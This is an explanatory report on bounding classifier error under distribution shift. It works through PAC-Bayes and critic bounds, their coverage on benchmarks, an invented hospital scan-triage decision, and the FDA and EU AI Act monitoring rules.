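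In tests by Garg and colleagues, a correction fitted on some shifts carried over poorly to others. They fitted a regression to difference-of-confidences estimates using labelled shifts with familiar subtypes, then applied it to new subtypes of the same classes. The correction reduced the average error of these estimates from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but the uncorrected thresholded estimate was off by only 10.2 points. A margin based on the familiar subtypes could have been far too small for the new ones.

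## How tight the bounds are on real shifts

To measure how tight a bound is, researchers take a shift whose target labels they know, compute the bound without those labels and compare it with the true error. When Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published bounds in 2023, none of the original papers had done this for its whole bound. Some had computed single terms, mostly for models simpler than neural networks.

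### Bounds computed from training data

Three bounds in the survey need no target labels under covariate shift and overlap, but two of them contain a complexity measure that is intractable for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson rebuilt those two, kept the third and, for comparison, added a fourth that needs target labels.

All four were vacuous at first, and the shift wasn't the main reason. The bounds measure source error on the cases used for training, so they need an extra term for how closely the network has adapted to those cases. PAC-Bayes bounds get this term by comparing two probability distributions over the network's weights. The user chooses the first, called the prior, without looking at the cases that enter the bound. The second, the posterior, is centred on the trained weights. If nothing has shifted, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

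average error ≤ observed error / γ + ( KL + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Here m is the number of cases, γ is a number between 0 and 1 the user sets in advance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. If both distributions add the same random noise to their central weights, KL is the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance of the noise.

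Suppose that a network is wrong on 8% of 5,000 cases, γ is 0.75 and δ is 0.05. If KL is 5,000, the bound is 277%. If KL is 100, it is 16.2%. Training usually moves the weights a long way from any centre chosen without data, which makes KL large. A data-dependent prior shortens the distance by using some of the training data to choose the centre:

1. Split the training data at random into two parts, for example 30% and 70%.
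2. Train the network on the first part for one pass, and centre the prior on the resulting weights.
3. Continue training from there on all the data, for up to five passes in this study, and centre the posterior on the final weights.
4. Compute the bound using only the cases in the second part.

The bound remains valid because the second part did not influence the prior. If training stopped after step 2, KL would be zero and the second part would be an ordinary hold-out sample. However, the bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained one, not to the error of the trained network itself.

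With data-dependent priors, some of the bounds became tight. The table describes how the four compared on the digit and X-ray tasks.

| How the bound accounts for the shift | Result | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|
| adds the change in how often randomly drawn networks disagree, plus a term that needs target labels | lowest overall | the term that needs target labels can dominate once the others are small |
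| weights each source mistake | a close second, and the lowest without target labels | the largest weight multiplies the KL term |
| multiplies the source error term by the largest weight | generally higher than the first two | the largest weight multiplies the KL term and the mistakes |
| adds a kernel-based distance between the two sets of images | dominated at first by that distance | the distance is the same for every classifier, so training can't reduce it |

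The second row shows how a shift can make a sampling problem worse. The largest weight was about 11 in both tasks. With a KL of 100 and a weighted error of 8%, the example's bound rises from 16.2% to 71% because the second term becomes 11 times as large. A bound of 71% isn't vacuous, but it is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing between two classes.

The KL divergence also kept growing during training, so the network with the lowest bound was generally not the one with the lowest target error. Breitholtz and Johansson conclude that the bounds can't be used to decide when to stop training. The bounds tended to be lower for network designs that performed well, but there was too little evidence to recommend them for choosing between models.

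The X-ray task was easier than a real change of hospital. The source combined one large collection of chest X-rays with 20% of a second collection, and the target was the remaining 80%. About 9% of the source images came from the same collection as the target, which is why the largest weight was 11. The weighted error is in effect the error on about 22,000 labelled images from the target population, and a hospital with that many labelled scans from its new scanner wouldn't need a label-free bound.

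The hospital, however, can leave out the KL term because its 5,000 labelled scans were never part of the training data, an advantage this study gave up. That is why the hospital's reweighted bounds in the earlier example were below 15%, and why the vacuous results for PAC-Bayes bounds don't apply to them.

### The critic bound on image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their critic bound with δ = 0.01 on networks trained in five ways, two of them domain-adversarial. The shifts included corrupted photographs, satellite images from later years, and photographs replaced by drawings or paintings. Each cell in the table gives the average absolute difference from the true error, in percentage points, followed by the coverage.

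| Method | Networks without domain-adversarial training | Networks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic bound on features | 28.1, 100% | 19.2, 100% |
| Critic bound on logits | 15.0, 98.9% | 9.4, 75.0% |
| The same without its sampling term | 8.3, 75.6% | 6.4, 41.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7, 30.0% | 8.4, 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9, 25.6% | 8.1, 18.3% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5, 16.7% | 10.9, 1.7% |
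| Average confidence | 10.6, 12.2% | 10.8, 1.7% |

The estimates are closer to the true error than the bound is, but they usually underestimate it. For a fairer comparison, Rosenfeld and Garg gave the estimates a safety margin too. They left out one dataset at a time, found how much they had to add to an estimate to reach a chosen coverage on the others, and tested the adjusted estimate on the dataset they had left out.

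With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, thresholded confidence covered 94.4% of shifts and was off by 15.0 points on average, the same as the critic bound on logits. But when the adjusted estimate was too low, it missed by 8.8 points on average. With a margin meant to give 99% coverage, thresholded confidence covered 97.8% and was off by 30.9 points on average, while confidence optimal transport covered only 95.6% and was off by 23.2 points. A fixed margin therefore works about as well as the critic bound if a user can accept a failure on one shift in twenty. Making failures rarer makes the estimate much looser, because a few shifts with very large shortfalls determine the size of the margin.

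Among the networks trained without domain-adversarial training, the critic bound failed only once, when it was too low by 0.1 points. Mishra and Liu repeated the calculation on the same networks plus one text classifier and also found one failure, where the bound was too low by 1.7 points. A single failure is very little evidence of how large the next one might be.

### Where the gap comes from

Based on the published averages, the sampling term accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the critic bound on logits and the true error. With the term, the bound was 15.0 points above the true error on average. Without it, the bound was 4.7 points above on average, including the 24.4% of cases where it was below the true error, by an average of 7.2 points. The term therefore added about 10.3 points.

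A second published figure supports this calculation. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the sampling term by 22%, which should add 2.3 points to the gap. Rosenfeld and Garg report an average error of 17.4 points at δ = 0.001, 2.4 points more than at δ = 0.01.

The same arithmetic works for the other versions of the bound, including the one with the discounted loss, which gives less weight to new cases that resemble old ones.

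| Version | Average amount above the true error | From the sampling term | From the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 28.1 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| Logits | 15.0 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Logits with the discounted loss of Mishra and Liu | 11.5 | 10.2 | 1.3 |

The critic's part is the amount by which its discrepancy exceeds the true rise in error. It is almost four times as large for critics on the features as for critics on the logits. More data would shrink the sampling term in every row but wouldn't remove the critic's part.

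The sampling term is large here because some target samples are small. More than a fifth of the shifts had fewer than 500 target cases, and some had as few as 68. With 68 cases and δ = 0.01, the term is at least 18 points no matter how much source data there is. With the hospital's 5,000 old scans and 2,000 new ones, it would be 5.5 points.

At the hospital's δ of 0.05, the term is 4.4 points. If the part from its critic were also 4.7 points, the bound would be about 9 points above the true error. The triage classifier would then need a true error below about 6% to get a bound below 15%, but it was already wrong on 8% of the old scans. Exact binomial limits would raise the 6% to about 7.7%, which is still less than 8%. A typical result on these benchmarks would therefore not be tight enough for this hospital, even if the new scanner had not increased the error. A mild shift could have a smaller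 gap than the average, but the averages don't show how the gap varies with the size of the shift.

Mishra and Liu reduced the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points by discounting. Most of the improvement came on shifts where the classifier was still accurate, which is the range that matters to the hospital. But coverage fell to 93.4% (6 failures in 91 predictions), below the 99% required by δ = 0.01. If the predictions were independent and each had a 1% chance of failing, 6 or more failures would occur less than once in a thousand such tests.

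The table suggests that almost all of the discounted bound's protection comes from the sampling term, which was only meant to cover chance. Without that term, the bound is only 1.3 points above the true error on average, and its coverage is 49.5%, about what one would expect of an unbiased estimate. With much larger samples, that term would shrink and coverage could fall to around 50%.

The original loss may have a milder form of the same problem. Its coverage without the sampling term was 75.6% in the first study and 68.1% when Mishra and Liu repeated it. Chance could explain a shortfall of 7 points with 68 target cases, but is unlikely to explain one with several thousand. On some of these shifts, the critic's discrepancy may really have been smaller than the rise in error, and the sampling term may have made up the difference.

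### How far the coverage figures carry

A coverage of 98.9% is one failure in 90 predictions. Mishra and Liu list the data released by the earlier study as 30 shifts from ten datasets, and three of the five training methods were not domain-adversarial, which gives 90 predictions. These overlap heavily because they share shifts and datasets. Even if they came from 90 independent shifts, the failure rate could be as high as 5.2%, at 95% confidence.

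Those ten datasets are also related. Four of them consist of regrouped ImageNet classes, and the networks for the other six were first trained on ImageNet. One failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 15% if only the 30 shifts counted as independent trials, and with a rate of 39% if only the ten datasets did. The dependence also weakens Mishra and Liu's significance test for the improvement from discounting, because the test treats the predictions as separate trials.

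The list leaves out the original study's eleventh dataset, images of tumour tissue from several hospitals, which is the only one that resembles the triage hospital's problem. The other ten datasets account for all 90 predictions, so the headline coverage probably includes no medical images.

When Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments, the bound failed at a rate above δ when δ was small, unlike in the original study. Their own loss brought the failure rate closer to δ at most settings but didn't remove the excess.

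The two results may differ only because they cover different networks. The original plot left out domain-adversarial networks, but the repeat's 130 combinations of shift and network include them. In the original study, the bound on logits failed for a quarter of the domain-adversarial networks. If the repeat's plot pools all the networks, such failures could explain the excess. The less favourable result is the safer guide for a user who doesn't know how a classifier was trained.

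Neither study has enough data to check a very small δ. With 90 predictions, a single failure gives an observed failure rate of 1.1%, which already exceeds δ = 0.01. Checking a failure rate of one in a thousand would take thousands of independent shifts.

Almost all the evidence comes from images. Mishra and Liu added one test on text, in which a linear classifier on top of the language model BERT labels online comments as toxic or not. They trained it on comments that don't mention Black people and tested it on comments that do. Its error rose from about 25% to 35%. The original critic bound was about 42% and the discounted bound about 37%, so both held. With roughly 9,000 validation comments from each population, the sampling term was about 3.6 points. Without it, the discounted bound would have been about 33%, below the true error.

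These studies use clinical data only to test whether critics can detect a harmful shift. Marchant and colleagues used patient records with five grades of heart disease. With only 20 target patients, their loss separated shifted from unshifted samples with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.913 for an earlier loss. This is a good result for detection, but it doesn't measure how far a bound would lie above the classifier's error.

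The networks are also fairly old. ResNet and DenseNet, the image networks used in the critic studies, date from 2016 and 2017, and BERT dates from 2019. Features from a current model trained on far more data could make the bound tighter, because a simple critic might come closer to the true labelling rule. They could also make it looser, because richer features give the critic more ways to tell old scans from new ones. The published averages can't show which effect is larger.

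Even a very reliable coverage figure describes only the shifts it was measured on, and it may not hold for a new one. Suppose the critic's condition holds on 95 of 100 benchmark shifts and fails badly on the other 5, so that coverage is about 95%. A hospital whose scanner change resembles one of the 5 would get a bound that is too low almost every time it ran the calculation, and collecting more scans would make the failure more certain. The 95% would apply to this hospital only if its shift were like a random draw from the benchmark list, and nobody built those lists by sampling from the shifts that hospitals face.

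## Deciding whether to keep a classifier running after a shift alarm

The triage hospital tolerates an error of 15%, and the bounds it has computed fall on both sides of that limit. The classifier may now miss urgent cases, which is a reason to switch it off, but it may also work as well as before, and the hospital would then lose a good tool.

### Arguments for and against relying on a favourable bound

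One argument for keeping the classifier running is that most changes in the inputs are harmless, and some evidence supports this. Badea and colleagues' monitor raised alarms over alterations that changed no output, and Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography detector did much better on two new scanners than on the third. But Badea and colleagues designed their alterations to be harmless, and three scanners are too few to show what share of real alarms are false.

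Stopping the classifier also makes some urgent cases wait longer, because staff have to sort the scans by hand or read them in order of arrival. The hospital should therefore compare the classifier with whatever would replace it. If staff who sort by referral text get 20% of cases wrong, a classifier with an error of at most 18.4% is the better choice, even though it fails the 15% limit. In that case, the hospital set its limit too low and should have measured the fallback's error before the alarm.

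The main argument against relying on the bound is that it depends on the link between old and new labels holding, and an alarm is evidence that this link may have broken. Suppose the link breaks in 2% of months, and the alarm goes off in 60% of those months and 8% of the others. In 1,000 months, there would be about 90 alarms, 12 of them in months with a broken link. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a broken link from 2% to 13%. If the bound is always too low when the link is broken, and fails with probability δ = 0.05 otherwise, a bound computed after an alarm fails about 18% of the time.

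In this example the link is intact in 87% of alarms, but the stated 5% failure rate is still far too low. A favourable bound is little evidence that the link is intact, because the hospital computes the bound from unlabelled scans, which a broken link need not affect. Finding the cause of the shift can help more. A broken link is much less likely if the manufacturer shows that both machines process images identically and nobody has changed the grading rules.

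Whether a 13% risk is acceptable depends on how much harm each wrong decision would do. If a broken link always made the classifier unacceptable, stopping would be better only if running a bad classifier for a month did more than about 6.5 times as much harm as going a month without a good one. The hospital can also shorten the period of risk by getting some labels quickly.

Labels are often slow to collect, but deciding whether to keep a classifier running may not require many of them. If a radiologist's reading counts as the true label for "urgent" or "routine", and each reading takes five minutes, labeling 300 scans takes 25 hours. The argument for bounding error without labels is much stronger for a cancer detector whose true labels come from biopsies and years of follow-up.

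A bound above the limit doesn't show that the classifier has become harmful. If the critic bound is as loose as it typically is on benchmarks, then with samples of the hospital's size it would be about 17% for a classifier whose error was still 8%. The hospital's critic bound of 18.4% is therefore compatible with almost no rise in error. To show harm, the hospital would need a lower bound on the error that is above 15%, which it can get from labelled new scans.

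### When the alarm selects the data

The failure probability δ refers to all possible draws of the data, but a hospital that computes a bound only after an alarm uses only some of those draws. Imagine 1,000 hospitals with the same old and new populations, each with its own samples. With δ = 0.05, the bound may be too low at 50 of them. Suppose the alarm goes off at 100. If all 50 failures are among those 100, half of the bounds computed after an alarm are wrong. In general,

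P( bound fails | alarm ) ≤ δ / P( alarm ) = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5

This holds because wrong bounds that coincide with an alarm can't outnumber all wrong bounds. It is a worst case, and only about 5 of the 100 bounds would be wrong if failures and alarms were unrelated. But they can be related when they depend on the same scans. For example, if the sample of old scans happens to contain too few difficult ones, the new scans look more unusual and the classifier looks more accurate.

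The hospital can avoid this problem by computing the bound on data that played no part in the alarm. The new scans must have arrived after the alarm, and the monitor must not have used the 5,000 labelled old scans as its reference. The monitor doesn't need labels, so it can use other scans from the archive.

If fresh data aren't available, the hospital can use a smaller δ. With an alarm probability of 0.1, a δ of 0.005 keeps the chance that a bound fails after an alarm at or below 5%. This raises the reweighted bound from 14.94% to about 16.3%, and the critic bound from 18.4% to 19.9%.

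The correction matters most when alarms are rare and caused partly by chance. If a scanner replacement changes the images so much that the alarm would go off in 95% of samples, the failure probability after an alarm is at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If the hospital has a rule to compute a bound after every equipment change, whether or not the alarm goes off, no correction is necessary.

Some shifts are also more likely than others to set off the alarm, which is why the alarm raised the probability of a broken link from 2% to 13% in the example. Fresh scans and a smaller δ don't help with this, because they only address unlucky samples.

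### Repeated checks

A hospital that computes a new bound every month with δ = 0.05 has up to a 60% chance that at least one bound fails in a year, even if the assumption always holds. If the failures were independent, the chance would be at most 46%.

To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the hospital can divide δ by the 12 planned checks and use 0.0042 each time. If it doesn't know how many checks there will be, it can use

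δ / ( k × (k + 1) )

for check number k. This gives 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042 for the first three checks, and the total never exceeds 0.05 however long the monitoring continues. Later checks need more data to reach the same bound.

The hospital can use the same 5,000 labelled old scans in every check until someone uses them to adjust the classifier. This works because the total holds even when failures are related.

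The same arithmetic applies to trying several methods on one shift. If five methods each have a δ of 0.05 and the team reports the lowest result, the failure probability can be as high as 25% even if all five assumptions hold.

### Mistakes that an average hides

A bound on overall error doesn't distinguish missed urgent cases from false alarms, which can affect patients very differently. If the overall error is 15%, 20% of new scans are urgent, and every mistake is a missed urgent case, the classifier misses 15/20, or 75%, of the urgent scans. If every mistake is a false alarm, it misses none.

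The classifier can also do badly on a small group without much effect on the overall error. Suppose it is wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 5% of cases, and wrong about 8% of everyone else. The overall error is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 8% = 12.6%, which is within the limit.

This distinction would matter in the mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues. The detector's Youden's index was 0.60 on one new scanner and 0.30 on another, and only about 2% of the test images were positive. If the whole difference came from missed cancers, overall error would differ by just 0.6 percentage points, compared with 29.4 points if it came entirely from false alarms. A limit on overall error would easily detect the increase in false alarms but almost certainly not the increase in missed cancers, which is more dangerous.

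The hospital should therefore set separate limits for missed urgent cases and for any group it wants to protect. Some methods can do this without new theory. Under covariate shift, the same importance weights apply to any count, so the hospital can bound the share of new scans that are missed urgent cases by weighting only the 200 missed urgent cases among its old scans. It has to divide δ among all the limits it wants to hold at once and estimate each bound from fewer mistakes.

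### What 300 labels can show

Suppose the hospital picks 300 of the new scans at random, has a radiologist label them, and finds that the classifier got 30 wrong. The exact binomial upper limit on the target error is then about 13.3% at δ = 0.05. This is below the hospital's limit, and it requires no assumption about how the new scans relate to the old ones. Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift are all allowed. (Hoeffding's limit would be 17.1%, so the choice of formula decides the outcome here.)

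With 300 labels, the hospital can use a simple rule. If it finds 34 mistakes or fewer, the upper limit is below 15%. If it finds 56 or more, the lower limit is above 15%, which is good evidence of harm. Anything in between is inconclusive. The chance of passing depends on the true error:

| True target error | Chance of 34 or fewer mistakes among 300 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 98% |
| 11% | 62% |
| 12.5% | 31% |
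| 15% | 4% |

A classifier whose error had stayed at 8% would almost always pass this check, but would usually fail if the check used a critic bound of typical looseness. If the true error were 11%, the hospital would need 450 to 500 labels for the classifier to have an 80% chance of passing.

The hospital must choose the scans to label at random. If it relied on follow-up tests of flagged patients, it would learn about false alarms but not missed cases. The person labelling the scans should not see the classifier's answer, which might influence their reading. If they mislabel up to 3% of scans, the measured error can be off by as much as 3 percentage points.

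A sample large enough to estimate the overall error may be too small to estimate the error on one class. If 60 of the 300 scans are urgent and the classifier misses 12 of them, the miss rate is 20%, but its upper limit is about 30%. If 1,000 scans were labelled and the classifier missed 40 of 200 urgent ones, the upper limit would fall to about 25%. In the mammography setting, where 2% of images are positive, 300 random images would include only about six positive ones.

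The result also applies only to the period the scans came from. If the hospital changes its referral rules the following month, it needs another sample or an assumption that connects the two periods.

### A procedure fixed before the alarm

The hospital should decide as much as possible in advance, including what staff will do if they have to switch the classifier off.

1. Before any alarm, set the limits for overall error, missed urgent cases and important groups. Choose δ, the number of planned checks, the order in which to try the methods, and who will label a sample.
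2. When an alarm goes off, find the cause. Check for changes to equipment, image-processing software, referral rules, patient mix and grading rules.
3. Reject every method whose assumption the cause is likely to break. A new grading rule, for instance, rules out all the label-free methods unless someone can limit the share of labels that it changed.
4. Compute the remaining bounds on data that did not trigger the alarm. If methods rest on different assumptions and nobody can say which is right, use the highest bound.
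5. Compare the result with each limit, then ask how large a violation of the assumption would reverse the decision. The gap between the bound and the limit is the share of changed labels that the decision can tolerate.
6. Choose one of the actions in the table.

| Action | When it is appropriate | What the hospital does next |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | the cause is known, the assumption is credible and the bound leaves a clear margin | keep monitoring and run a small labelled check |
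| Continue with a labelled sample | the bound is close to the limit or above it, but there is no sign of serious harm | label a random sample by a fixed date |
| Restrict use | the doubt concerns cases that staff can recognise, such as children or grainy scans | send those cases to a radiologist |
| Stop | labels show an error above the limit, or harm is plausible and labels will not arrive soon enough | use the fallback until new evidence supports a restart |

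A hospital can reduce irrelevant alarms by using a test for harmful shift. One such test is Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues built from the same kind of critic that Marchant and colleagues study. Such tests don't put an upper limit on the error, so the rest of the procedure stays the same.

Restricting use can also make the decision depend less on the assumption. The classifier got 200 of the 4,000 clear scans in the old data wrong, so the exact limit on its error for clear scans is 5.6%. If a radiologist reads all the grainy scans and the mix of clear scans hasn't changed, up to 9.4% of the labels of clear scans could have changed without pushing the classifier's error on them above 15%. But radiologists then have to sort 40% of the new scans themselves.

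### The triage hospital decides

The table collects the results for the invented hospital. Each method needed its own kind of shift, so the results come from different versions of the example, and a lower number doesn't mean a method is better.

| Method | Result | What has to hold | After a scanner replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence over a family of classifiers | at least 88% + λ | a small joint error | too high for any value of λ |
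| Optimal transport | 56% + 2λ | smooth scores and a small joint error | too high for any value of λ |
| Certificate for a noisy classifier | 12.65% | a limit on how far images have moved, and unchanged class frequencies | suits the cause, but applies to a classifier the hospital doesn't use |
| Reweighting with estimated weights | 14.94% | covariate shift, overlap and a stable mix within each kind of scan | plausible if the same image still carries the same risk |
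| Prediction sets | 19.2% | covariate shift and valid weight intervals | plausible on the same condition |
| Known groups with estimated shares | 14.7% | an unchanged error rate in each group | doubtful, since the images change in every group |
| Label shift | 15.1% | an unchanged appearance of each class | rejected |
| Critic | 18.4% | a rise in error no larger than the critic's discrepancy | plausible if the grading rules are the same |
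| Confidence and agreement estimates | 9% to 12.2% | a stable link between outputs and mistakes | not an upper limit |
| 300 random labels, 30 mistakes | 13.3% | a random sample and correct labels | unaffected by the type of shift |

For the classifier in use, that leaves the critic and the methods based on covariate shift. Reweighting and prediction sets both assume covariate shift, so the hospital can use whichever of the two it chose in advance. It chose reweighting, which gives 14.94%.

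The reweighted bound is below the limit by only 0.06 points. One changed label in about 1,700 scans could erase that margin, and the critic bound is well above the limit, so the hospital shouldn't keep the classifier running because of the reweighted bound alone. But nothing indicates that the classifier is harmful, so stopping it immediately would be hard to justify.

The hospital decides to keep the classifier running while it labels a sample of scans. Until the labels arrive, a radiologist reads the grainy scans, on which the classifier was wrong four times as often as on clear ones. Two weeks later, the hospital finds 30 mistakes in the 300 labelled scans. The upper limit on the error rate is 13.3%, so the hospital returns the classifier to full use and continues to label a smaller random sample.

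The hospital had agreed beforehand to decide from the labelled sample alone, so only that sample's δ of 0.05 counts. If it had agreed to accept either the reweighted bound or the labelled result as long as one was below 15%, the two failure probabilities would have added up to 10%. If this had been one of 12 planned checks with δ split equally among them, 30 mistakes in 300 would have given a limit of about 15.4%, and the hospital would have needed more labels before it could lift the restriction.

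### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sought advice on questions very similar to the hospital's. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, what should trigger a more intensive evaluation, how users define and respond to worse performance, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. According to the FDA, developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. The request, which closed for comment on 1 December 2025, was not guidance and set no requirements.

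The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The final version was still pending at the start of October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made it a top priority for the next 12 months.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The paper describes several ways to match the amount of monitoring after release to a device's risk. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would make it more important to measure errors after deployment. But the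 paper sets no current expectations, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes, and it doesn't directly concern a classifier that only sorts scans into two classes.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime (current text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk and follow a documented plan. Providers of medical devices can include the required elements in the plans they already keep under existing product law. The purpose of monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

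Article 72 doesn't specify a maximum error or a statistical method. A provider could record its limits, its δ and its rules for restricting or stopping a classifier in the monitoring plan. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027.

A scan-triage classifier may well fall under these rules. According to draft Commission guidelines quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, systems for triaging emergency patients may qualify as medical devices. Those that also meet the conditions in Article 6(1) of the Act are high-risk.

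It is less clear when Article 72 starts to apply to them. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems. According to its text on EUR-Lex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain public services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

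Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the monitoring duty as already in force for certain Annex I products. But the rule that makes those products high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check don't apply until August 2028. A provider can avoid the legal uncertainty by starting monitoring now, which medical-device law requires anyway.

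The AI Act's rules generally apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a scanner changes a classifier's inputs but not obviously its design, so an older triage classifier could remain outside the rules even after a shift that makes it much less accurate. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
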